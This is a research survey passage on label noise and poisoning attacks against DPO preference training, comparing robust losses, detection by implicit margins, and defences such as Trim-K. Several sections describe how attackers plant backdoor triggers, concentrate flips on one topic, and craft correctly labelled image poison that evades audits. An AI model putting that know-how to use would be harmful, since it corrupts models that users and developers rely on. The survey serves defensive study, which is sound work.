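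The ROPO paper tests the method's components by training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped. The model trained with DPO won 82.7% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. The modified loss raised this to 86.3%, and discarding high-loss pairs raised it to 88.1%. Adding new responses from the policy gave 87.7%, so they didn't help at this flip rate.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. On an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the GPT-4 win rates were 63.1% for Hölder-DPO, 60.6% for Dr. DPO, 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO. The order was the same on a 12-billion-parameter model.

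Qu and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison. They trained Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-5.1 then compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so a method can win fewer than half and still beat DPO.

| Method | Summaries (20% / 30% / 40% flips) | Dialogue (20% / 30% / 40% flips) |
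|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1% / 11.1% / 11.0% | 18.6% / 14.4% / 13.1% |
| rDPO | 45.4% / 53.6% / 52.4% | 44.5% / 49.9% / 41.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4% / 60.9% / 49.6% | 60.5% / 60.6% / 39.9% |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% / 61.1% / 61.1% | 65.1% / 74.0% / 40.6% |

PACMR-DPO clearly led on summaries with 40% of labels flipped and on dialogue with 30% flipped. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the three best methods were too close to separate with 800 prompts. The learned weights help to explain this, because the network gave correct and flipped labels almost the same average weight there, 0.52 and 0.50. On summaries with 20% flipped, the averages were 0.72 and 0.33.

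A version trained with trusted labels did about as well overall as PACMR-DPO. Qu and colleagues also tried a fixed weight of σ(m), without a network. This weighting closely resembles Dr. DPO at its default setting, and its win rate on summaries was almost identical to Dr. DPO's.

To test GAPO, Cho and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of the preference labels flipped at random. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8% with GAPO, 27.4% with Dr. DPO and 25.1% with SimPO. The 0.4-point gap between GAPO and Dr. DPO is smaller than the standard deviation across GAPO's training runs on unflipped data, which was 0.7 points.

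Results on unaltered datasets are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values of ε on Anthropic's data and found that 0.1 gave the best implicit reward accuracy. With that setting, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. Wu and colleagues take this result, and Dr. DPO's lead when no extra labels were flipped, as evidence that the data already contained errors. But a modified loss can also help in other ways, such as by changing how quickly margins grow.

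Cho and colleagues also tested systematic errors. Using Anthropic's data and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they flipped labels to favour shorter responses. GAPO had the highest reward accuracy. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO was less accurate than ordinary DPO. This is probably because the biased labels agreed with one another, so the model learned the bias and Dr. DPO gave less weight to the correct labels that contradicted it.

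## What poisoned pairs do to the implicit reward

Random label flips leave the more popular response ahead as long as they affect fewer than half of each pair's labels. An attacker can choose which labels to flip, so changing a very small share of the dataset can reverse the implicit reward on one subject.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and 1,500 of them are about one topic, such as a particular medicine. In every pair, 90% of raters prefer the better response, so the correct margin is 2.20. An attacker flips 1,000 labels at random within that topic. This is only 1% of the dataset, but two thirds of the topic's labels are now wrong. The share of labels favouring the better response is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 0.37, and the ideal margin becomes −0.55. The effect of the same 1,000 flips depends on how widely the attacker spreads them:

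| Pairs among which the attacker spreads 1,000 flips | Wrong labels | Labels favouring the better response | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole dataset) | 1% | 89% | 2.11 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 3,000 | 33% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 1,500 | 67% | 37% | −0.55 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

The attack hardly changes the implicit reward's overall accuracy. If the reward matched 90% of raters' choices before the attack, it now matches 10% of their choices about the medicine and still 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8% on correctly labelled test pairs. On test pairs held out from the poisoned dataset, it falls only to 89.6%, because most of the test labels about the medicine are also wrong.

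The corrections for random noise don't help here. Setting the flip rate in rDPO to the true overall rate of 1% moves the topic's margin from −0.55 to −0.56. Dr. DPO at its default setting pushes the margin towards the false majority without limit.

These figures are for a policy that can fit the topic separately from the rest of the data. In a language model, correct pairs about other medicines might move the margin back towards the correct answer, or the flipped pairs might also make the model's answers about those medicines worse.

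### What attackers can change and what they want

Developers often outsource labelling or accept data from several sources, so attackers may have access to different parts of a preference pair. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses one who adds new pairs but leaves the existing ones unchanged. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests attackers who flip labels and, in some experiments, also add a trigger to the prompts. In vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, an attacker may be able to alter the images.

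Attackers also have different aims. One may want the model to be generally harmful, for example by complying with unsafe requests. Another may want it to match a target policy, which is a complete set of output probabilities. A third may want a backdoor that only a trigger activates, so that the model still passes ordinary tests.

Pairs containing a trigger that never occurs in ordinary prompts form a small topic of their own, in which the attacker controls every label. This corresponds to the last row of the table, with no correct labels to counteract the poisoned ones. Causing general harm by flipping labels is harder because the attacker has to outweigh correct labels on many subjects.

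Researchers measure success differently for each aim, so their results are hard to compare. PoisonBench (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of how vulnerable language models are to data poisoning. Yang and colleagues cite it among the evidence that attackers can use preference data to steer a model towards outcomes they choose.

### The fixed effect of a flip

Flipping a pair's label changes the sign of its implicit margin m, so the DPO loss changes from ℓ(m) to ℓ(−m), where ℓ(m) is again −log σ(m). The difference is

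ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = log [σ(m) / σ(−m)] = m.

A flip therefore adds the pair's implicit margin to the training loss, and changes the gradient by the gradient of that margin.

This change is constant for a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a fixed list of features and θ is the list of parameters that training adjusts. The margin is then β θ · Δψ plus a constant, where Δψ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The margin's gradient is therefore β Δψ for every θ.

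The weights in the DPO gradient give the same result. At a margin of zero, a correctly labelled pair pushes θ by 0.5 β Δψ in the direction that favours the chosen response, and a flipped pair pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction. At a margin of 3, the correct label pushes by 0.05 β Δψ and the flipped one by 0.95 β Δψ. In both cases, flipping the label changes the push by a total of β Δψ.

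An analyst can therefore calculate the effect of each possible flip before training and add up the effects of several flips. The same method doesn't work for the trained parameters, which depend on the whole dataset in a more complicated way.

In a language model, the features change as training adjusts the network. Yang and colleagues prove that the change in gradient still has an exact formula for other differentiable policies, but it generally depends on the current parameters. They also find that the change is constant for explicit reward models that are linear in their features. A constant change makes DPO easier to analyse, but it isn't evidence that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF.

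### How many flips a target policy requires

Yang and colleagues use the fixed changes to analyse an attacker with a target policy. Let θ† be the parameters of that policy and g† the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Their loss is the sum of the DPO losses over all pairs, plus a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. It has a single minimum, where the gradient is zero. Flipping a set of labels therefore produces exactly the target policy if and only if

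sum of β Δψ over the flipped pairs = −g†.

Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and one may not exist because the attacker can use only the pairs in the dataset. Yang and colleagues develop two approximate search methods and prove conditions under which each finds the right set. If the sum is slightly off, the trained parameters miss the target by at most the size of the remaining gradient divided by the curvature of the loss.

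The equation also gives a minimum number of flips. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no Δψ is longer than 2, so the attacker needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β) flips.

Suppose there are 100,000 pairs, β is 0.1, and the average gradient per pair at the target has a length of 0.002. The total gradient then has a length of at most 200. If it reaches 200, the attacker needs to flip at least 1,000 pairs, or 1% of the data. If the clean data opposed the target twice as strongly, the attacker would need to flip at least 2%.

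Yang and colleagues observe that a smaller β weakens the effect of each flipped label, so more flips may be needed to cancel a given g†. It also weakens the effect of correct labels, so a small β isn't safer in general. Only the quadratic penalty keeps its strength as β shrinks, and standard DPO doesn't have one.

They also derive tests that can rule out an attack. If B is the length of the largest change from one flip, no set of K flips can reduce the gradient at the target to ε or less when

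(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² [K + μ K(K − 1)].

Here μ measures how closely the changes from two pairs can align in direction. It is 0 if all the changes are at right angles and 1 if at least two lie along the same line. If B is 0.2 and K is 100, the combined change from the 100 flips can be at most 2 when μ is 0, 9.1 when μ is 0.2, and 20 when μ is 1. Flips on similar pairs reinforce one another, which is why concentrating them on one topic is so effective.

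Passing the test protects against only one target policy, so an attacker who would accept any of several harmful policies may find another that needs fewer flips. Failing the test doesn't mean an attack is possible, because the available changes may not add up to the required total.

To test the search methods, Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one experiment with 50 pairs, they flipped seven labels and used the resulting policy as the target. Both methods found the seven flips. The attacked policy was about 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the target. This confirms that the methods can find a successful attack when one exists, but we can't infer from it how few flips would make a language model dangerous, because seven flips are 14% of this dataset and the target was different from the clean policy but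 not otherwise harmful.

### Adding pairs to DPO and RLHF datasets

Nika and colleagues study how many pairs an attacker must add to reach a target policy under DPO and under RLHF. They assume a powerful attacker who, for example, knows the full training setup and can find a pair with any required difference in features. In their analysis, the DPO policy is log-linear and the RLHF reward model is linear.

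Let n be the number of clean pairs, d the distance between the target's parameters and the reference policy's, and w the length of the reward model's parameters when the target is the best policy. Leaving aside rounding and the attacker's tolerance for error, the bounds are

DPO needs at least λd²/0.278 − n added pairs,

RLHF needs at most (λw² + 2nw)/0.278 added pairs.

The coefficient λ sets the strength of a quadratic penalty on the parameters in both methods. Nika and colleagues conclude from these bounds that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy.

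The conclusion depends heavily on how much clean data there is. If both methods use the same features, w equals βd. With β at 0.1, d at 10 and λ at 1, the bounds are approximately as follows:

| Clean pairs | DPO needs at least | RLHF needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 4 |
| 100 | 260 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7,200 |

In this example, the bounds show that DPO is harder to attack only when there are at most about 43 clean pairs. With 100 clean pairs, either method could require more poisoned pairs than the other. With 1,000, the DPO bound provides no information. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when the clean dataset is large relative to the distance d. They consider it reasonable to assume that the target is far from the reference policy, but preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so the target would have to be very far away for the bound to be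 informative.

The penalty is a more basic problem. The lower bound for DPO is proportional to the penalty's weight λ, but standard DPO has no penalty, so λ is zero and the bound is useless. Even with a penalty, using the same λ for both methods favours DPO. A policy at distance d corresponds to reward parameters of length only βd, so at β = 0.1 the penalty on the policy is 100 times the penalty on the equivalent reward model. This accounts for the difference between 360 and 4 in the first row.

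Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the original dataset. But the proportional growth appears in the upper bounds, which show how many added pairs are sufficient, not how many are necessary.

### Poisoning language models with 7 billion parameters

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned the DPO training of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, which has 42,537 pairs. For backdoor attacks, they added a trigger to some prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs. In the other attacks, they flipped labels without changing the prompts.

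They compared poisoning random pairs with several ways of selecting pairs. The most effective one used the implicit rewards of a policy that they had already trained on the clean data. GPT-4 then rated the poisoned models' responses to 200 test prompts from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful responses. The table gives the scores for backdoored Llama 2 models after two and five passes through the data:

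| Share of pairs poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough to install a backdoor, but only with selected pairs and more than two training passes. After two passes, 0.5% had hardly more effect than 0.1%. The effect also varied between models. A second measure was the difference between a reward model's ratings with and without the trigger. After five passes with selected pairs, Mistral 7B scored 1.6 on this measure at 0.5% poison and 4.6 at 1%, while Llama 2 scored 2.5 and 3.0.

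Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5% with earlier work on RLHF, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024), in which an attacker needed to poison at least 4% of the data. That work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite its threshold as 3–4% in one place and 4–5% in another.

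The two figures aren't directly comparable. Poisoning a random 4% of the pairs gave DPO a harm score of 3.43, almost the same as poisoning a selected 0.5%. Selection could therefore account for most of the apparent difference between DPO and PPO. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting pairs, by the difference in reward between the two responses, but this didn't make their attack more efficient. This suggests that DPO may be more vulnerable to a well-informed attacker, perhaps because PPO-based training has two stages and the policy never learns directly from the poisoned labels. A proper comparison would use the same poisoned pairs and the same evaluation for both methods.

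The selected attack also assumes that the attacker can train a similar model on the clean data. The most useful pairs differed between models, and Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who guesses the wrong model could lose much of the advantage over random poisoning.

Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, and even backdoor attacks on random pairs were more effective than attacks without a trigger on selected pairs. This difference fits the calculation at the start of the section, since only the backdoor attacker avoids competition from correct labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider a 25% attack impractical and recommend checking prompts for tampering.

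Poisoning also became more effective as training went on and when β was lower. A given implicit margin corresponds to a larger difference in log-ratios when β is lower. Two models could therefore have the same negative margin even though the one trained with the lower β was much more likely to write the harmful response.

An evaluator who tests only prompts without the trigger may find normal implicit rewards. Developers also cannot rely on high loss to identify the poisoned pairs. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, most of the poisoned pairs remained.

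### Poison with correct labels

An attacker may not need false labels. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned DPO training for vision-language models by changing only the images in a small share of the training pairs. The changes were too slight for people to notice, and the chosen response was still the better one. They report that poisoning 2% of the data made the attack succeed in up to 98% of attempts, while accuracy on other images remained largely intact.

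In one task, the attacker wants the model to identify pictures of Donald Trump as Joe Biden but still recognise Biden correctly. The attack needs no trigger, and the Trump pictures used to test it are unaltered.

This is possible because, as with text, training on one pair also changes the margins of other pairs, roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two pairs' gradients. Small changes to an image can alter a pair's gradient even when a person would describe the picture the same way. Jian and Yang derive a condition under which many training steps on such pairs reverse the model's preference on the target images. The condition depends on how well the gradients align and on the share of poisoned data.

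The implicit reward may look normal on the poisoned pairs because it ranks the better response first, as an honest rater would. The false preference appears only on the target images, so checking labels or measuring implicit reward accuracy on the training data would not expose this attack.

The result doesn't carry over directly to text, because even the smallest edit changes a whole character or token, which a reader might notice. Jian and Yang assume the attacker has the weights of the model from which DPO starts, but they also report that the attack transfers between models, so starting from a private checkpoint may not be enough protection.

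### Removing the pairs whose flips would matter most

The fixed effect of a flip can also help defenders. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, score each pair by β‖Δψ‖, which measures how much flipping its label would change the gradient. Swapping the two responses reverses Δψ but doesn't change its length, so a defender can compute the correct scores from poisoned data without knowing which labels are false.

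Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. It doesn't try to find the flipped pairs. The developer has to choose K, which should be at least as large as the number of flips. A variant called Soft-Trim-K gives the high-scoring pairs less weight instead of removing them. In the main experiments, where K was 48,000, it gave the highest-scoring pair a weight of about 0.09, and the weights rose gradually to 1 at the cutoff.

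The guarantee compares the average gradient under Trim-K with the gradient that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. For a log-linear policy, N pairs and any attack with at most K flips, the difference is at most

trimming bias + Kδ / (N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The second term limits the damage from flips that survive. The trimming bias is the change caused by discarding pairs, and it would exist even if every label were correct. If S is the sum of the K highest scores, this bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N.

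This explicit bound is never better than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO. Without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, and the limit on the trimming bias alone is at least that large. If N is 100,000, K is 1,000 and every score is 0.2, the bound is 0.002 for ordinary DPO and about 0.006 for Trim-K. Trim-K can still help if the trimming bias is much smaller than its limit and a few pairs have unusually high scores, but a defender can't measure the bias without the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank different robust methods.

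Even a very small change in the average gradient can be harmful. In the medicine example, 1,000 flips change it by at most 0.002 at β = 0.1, but they reverse the topic's margin because few other pairs determine the policy's behaviour there. Yang and colleagues bound the change in the policy's parameters by dividing the gradient bound by the lowest curvature of the loss in any direction. When a topic has few pairs, that curvature is low and the bound becomes very loose. A quadratic penalty raises the curvature, but it also limits how much the policy learns from correct labels.

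The methods were tested on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped and K set to the exact number of flips. The measure was the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean data and each policy trained on attacked data, using sets of 100 candidate responses. A divergence of zero would mean the attack had no effect.

When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because the attacker chose the kind of pair that the method removes.

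The second attack aimed at a target policy, using one of the search methods from the researchers' earlier paper. With a quadratic penalty, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO, 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 for Trim-K. Trim-K discarded 48,000 pairs but reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with DPO.

Yang and colleagues call flipping 30% of labels a severe stress test. In further experiments on three datasets, the versions with a penalty did better than DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of labels, but when the attacker flipped fewer, the defence could change the policy more than the attack did. The backdoor and image attacks above poisoned only 0.5–5% of the data, and the guarantee doesn't cover them anyway because they also change prompts or images.

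Choosing K is difficult because a developer who suspects an attack rarely knows how many labels the attacker flipped. If K is smaller than the number of flips, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is much larger, the developer throws away useful data.

### Protection against shifted preferences

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains the policy for the worst case among preference distributions close to the training distribution. It doesn't assume an attacker or a number of flips. The distributions can differ in the proportions of user groups, in the prompts, and in the preferences themselves. For each kind of change, the developer sets a radius that limits how large a change the policy should withstand.

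For preferences, a radius ρ means that up to a share ρ of the probability for any pair may move from one label to the other. With one recorded label per pair, and a cost of 1 for moving all the probability, the worst-case loss is

ℓ(m) + ρ max(m, 0).

The added term follows from the identity ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m. When the policy ranks a pair as the label does, the loss is the same as in conservative DPO with a flip rate of ρ. The margin for a pair with one label therefore stops growing at a finite value.

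This limit applies to each pair separately, whereas the limit in Trim-K applies to the total number of flips. An attacker who changes one label moves all of that pair's probability, which is outside any radius below 1. Setting ρ to 0.01 because an attacker might control 1% of the data would leave the medicine topic almost unprotected, since two thirds of its labels are wrong. Covering that topic would require a radius above one half, and the policy would then learn nothing from any pair with a single label.

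The adjustment for groups could make the effect of poisoning worse. TPO gives more weight to groups with high losses so that the policy doesn't neglect a minority. In the example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.66 on the poisoned topic and 0.33 on the others, because the poisoned topic's labels contradict one another more often. If the developer treats that topic as a separate group, TPO will tend to give the false labels more influence over the parameters that all topics share.

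Jian and Yang prove that, for log-linear policies, the trained parameters approach the best ones for TPO's own objective as the data grow. The error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many pairs. But the theorem assumes that the training pairs come from the distribution around which the developer sets the radii. If an attacker has poisoned that distribution, more data from it bring the policy closer to the solution for the poisoned preferences.

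## Using the implicit reward to find bad data and test a suspect model

The implicit reward can help find mistakes in preference data or in a trained model. A developer who doubts some of the labels can train a policy on the data and look for pairs where the policy gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward. This assumes that the policy has learned mostly correct preferences. An evaluator who doubts the policy can't assume that, and needs pairs with trustworthy labels to test it.

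### Why mislabelled pairs tend to have low margins

Suppose 100 pairs each compare a polite answer with a rude one, and 10 of the labels are false. Each margin has two parts, one from a politeness parameter shared by all the pairs and one from a parameter specific to that pair. At the start, 90 labels push the shared parameter up and 10 push it down, so it moves 80 times as fast as any pair's own parameter. By the time the shared part reaches 2.2, the correctly labelled pairs have margins of about 2.2 and the mislabelled pairs have margins of about −2.2. A developer who checks the margins then can identify all ten false labels.

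The difference in margin between mislabelled and correctly labelled pairs shrinks as training continues. A pair with a margin of −2.2 has a weight of 0.9 in the DPO gradient, while a pair with a margin of 2.2 has a weight of 0.1. The parameters specific to the mislabelled pairs therefore grow nine times as fast, until the policy has memorised the false labels and those margins are positive too. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, almost no negative margins remained after five passes through the data. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring margins early, or by measuring each pair with a policy that didn't train on it, as Khorasani and colleagues did for a different purpose.

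Neither precaution helps when the bad pairs are consistent with one another. In the medicine example from the previous section, the attack makes most labels on the topic wrong, so the ideal margin favours the worse response. The pairs with negative margins are then the correctly labelled ones, and a developer who reversed them would make those labels wrong too.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found an extreme case in supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on three poisoned datasets for two passes and ranked the examples by loss, treating a high loss as suspicious. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, but they got 0.03 on one dataset and zero on the other two. The poisoned examples all taught the same simple behaviour, so the models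 learned them better than the clean ones. Flagging unusually low losses instead would have worked in this test, but a defender would have to know in advance which kind of error to expect.

### An audit of Anthropic's dialogue data

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tracks the margins of doubtful pairs during a DPO run on Anthropic's dialogue data. It selects these pairs without using the implicit reward, so the margins provide a separate check on the selection.

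Their selection method approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each participant with its average contribution to all the groups it could join. Computing this exactly for training data would require retraining a model many times. They used prompts instead:

1. For each of the 160,800 pairs, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model which response is better, and record the log-probability of the human rater's choice.
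3. Repeat the question 15 times, each time with one of the similar pairs and its label as an example in the prompt.
4. Average the changes in log-probability and compare the result with those of the neighbouring pairs.

A large fall means the label conflicts with the labels of similar pairs. Large rises were also suspicious, because they mostly occurred where the model had initially given the rater's choice a very low probability. Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most unusual pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini found fault with 32% of the flagged labels, compared with 15% of randomly chosen ones. Including faulty labels among the neighbours, it confirmed 3,873 mistakes.

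They then trained the Qwen model with DPO on the whole dataset for one pass. Near the end, the margins were as follows:

| Group of training pairs | Mean implicit margin | Ranked as labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | +0.72 | 71% |
| Flagged, then cleared by Gemini | +0.53 | 64% |
| Confirmed mistakes | −0.22 | 41% |

After 100 of the 1,254 training steps, the losses of confirmed mistakes and cleared pairs were statistically indistinguishable, but by step 200 they had clearly diverged. The gradients already differed at step 100. The direction of the next 500 training steps opposed 57% of the confirmed mistakes, compared with 37% of the clean pairs.

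The chosen responses had negative implicit rewards even in the clean pairs, averaging −0.86. With β at 0.05, their log-probabilities had fallen by about 17. A negative reward for a chosen response is therefore not a sign of a bad label. The rejected responses had a lower average reward than the chosen ones in the clean pairs, at −1.57, but a higher one in the confirmed mistakes, at −1.00 compared with −1.22.

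The difference is much clearer in the averages than in individual pairs. If 15% of labels are wrong, roughly the rate Gemini found in random pairs, flagging every negative margin would catch 59% of the mistakes at the accuracies in the table. It would also flag 29% of the correct labels, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right.

Even so, the margin detected confirmed mistakes better than the prompt-based score that had selected the candidates. Ranking pairs by their DPO loss at step 600 gave an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.66 for the prompt-based score. This is equivalent to ranking by margin, since the loss falls as the margin rises. The two methods needed similar compute, but the prompt-based score is available before training.

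It is uncertain how many of the confirmed mistakes are real. Gemini was the only arbitrator for the training data, and no person checked its decisions. On a smaller set of test pairs, Gemini and two models from other companies all agreed only 48% of the time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model and the arbitrators may share preferences. Some of the negative margins could therefore mark pairs where people and language models prefer different responses.

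Correcting the data had a small effect. Reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs raised implicit reward accuracy on the original test set from 68.5% to 69.0%, in one training run for each version. Song and colleagues also continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each version. On 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini reversed, accuracy was 71.9% with the corrected data and 68.3% with the original data, but the gain over the whole corrected test set was 0.15 points. Fujisawa and colleagues used a detection score based on Hölder-DPO to remove suspected mislabels from the same dataset and reported a significant improvement.

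### Reversing labels during training

Some methods use the margin to correct labels while the policy is still learning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed one of these, *CompassDPO* (originally called wDPO), for safety training. For each pair, it calculates how much the loss would fall if the label were reversed. By the identity in the previous section, this is the negative of the margin, so the pairs with the most negative margins are the candidates for correction. CompassDPO mixes in the loss for the opposite label, as cDPO does, but with a separate weight for each pair. This weight is zero for most pairs, and its average over each batch is capped. Correction starts only after 30% of training, when the margins have become more informative. CompassDPO also reduces the influence of the pairs with the highest remaining losses, without discarding them.

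Liu and colleagues trained four models on about 27,000 safety comparisons without adding any false labels. A GPT-4.1 model then judged the responses:

| Model | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate | CompassDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

Dr. DPO never reverses a label, but it achieved over 80% of CompassDPO's gain on every model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving contradicted pairs less influence. These win rates don't show whether the labels CompassDPO reversed were wrong.

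*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) subtracts a running average from each pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low one that it is flipped, and one near zero that the responses are tied. Each pair receives a weight for each of these three states, and the loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed and a term that shrinks the margin. As in CompassDPO, correction starts after a warm-up period.

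Subtracting the average margin can make a correctly labelled pair look flipped. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a score of −1. The policy gives the recorded preference a probability of 73%, but PLC-DPO counts the pair as evidence of a flip. This may be why the flip weight averaged about 27% when Cho and colleagues had flipped only 5% of the labels. It rose to 47% when they flipped 30%.

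PLC-DPO nevertheless improved the models' output. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method, rDPO, won 55.5%. In a smaller experiment, removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether PLC-DPO's corrections reach the false labels. They compared it with their own method, RW-DPO, which gives each pair a reliability weight w and models the probability of the recorded label as

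w p + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where p is the policy's probability for the recorded preference. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the margin is clearly negative. RW-DPO scales the margins but doesn't subtract their average.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The win rates are against DPO trained on the original labels, and the last two columns show how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs:

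| Labels flipped | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO correction on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO was no better than chance at picking out flipped pairs to correct, yet its policy was about as good as RW-DPO's. A better policy is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the bad labels. Both methods also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, so part of their advantage may come from limiting the influence of some pairs, whether or not their labels are wrong.

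This finding conflicts with Cho and colleagues' report that PLC-DPO's flip weight detected flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.73 when 20% of the labels were false. The different measures may explain part of the conflict. Luo and colleagues counted all the weight that the loss puts on the reversed label, and PLC-DPO's term for ties also pushes against the recorded label whenever the margin is positive. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

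### Difficult pairs that look mislabelled

Even a developer who knew every true margin couldn't identify every flipped label. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate when a pair has one label and is equally likely to be flipped or clean. For a true margin d, it is

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The rate is 25% at a margin of 1.1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Recovering every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of around log n or larger. For 100,000 pairs that is about 11.5, which means near-unanimous agreement on every pair.

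Flips are usually less common than correct labels, which makes a contradicted label harder to interpret. Suppose a label goes against a majority whose size the developer knows. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is an error rather than an honest minority opinion:

| Majority that the label contradicts | If 5% of labels are flipped | If 20% of labels are flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14% | 43% |
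| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

In both cases, a label that contradicts a 75% majority probably records what the annotator preferred, so reversing all such labels would remove a real minority view from the data.

In practice, margins are estimates, which adds more errors. In a simulation where flips occurred only on pairs with strong true preferences, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels, and 91% of its flags were right. On the Qwen model, where Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, and at most half of its flags were right. In the audit of Anthropic's data, the pairs that Gemini cleared also had lower margins than the clean sample.

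Qi and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that discarding difficult pairs can remove useful training data, because a new model learned more from the lowest-margin pairs than from random ones. A safer approach is to have people review the pairs with the lowest margins and change only the labels they find wrong. The margin only shows that the policy ranks the two responses differently from the label, but a reviewer can read both to judge whether the label is wrong.

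### Checks on a model with untrusted data

An evaluator who has a finished model and its reference policy, but not the preference data, can still compute implicit rewards for new pairs. Several comparisons can then help expose a problem.

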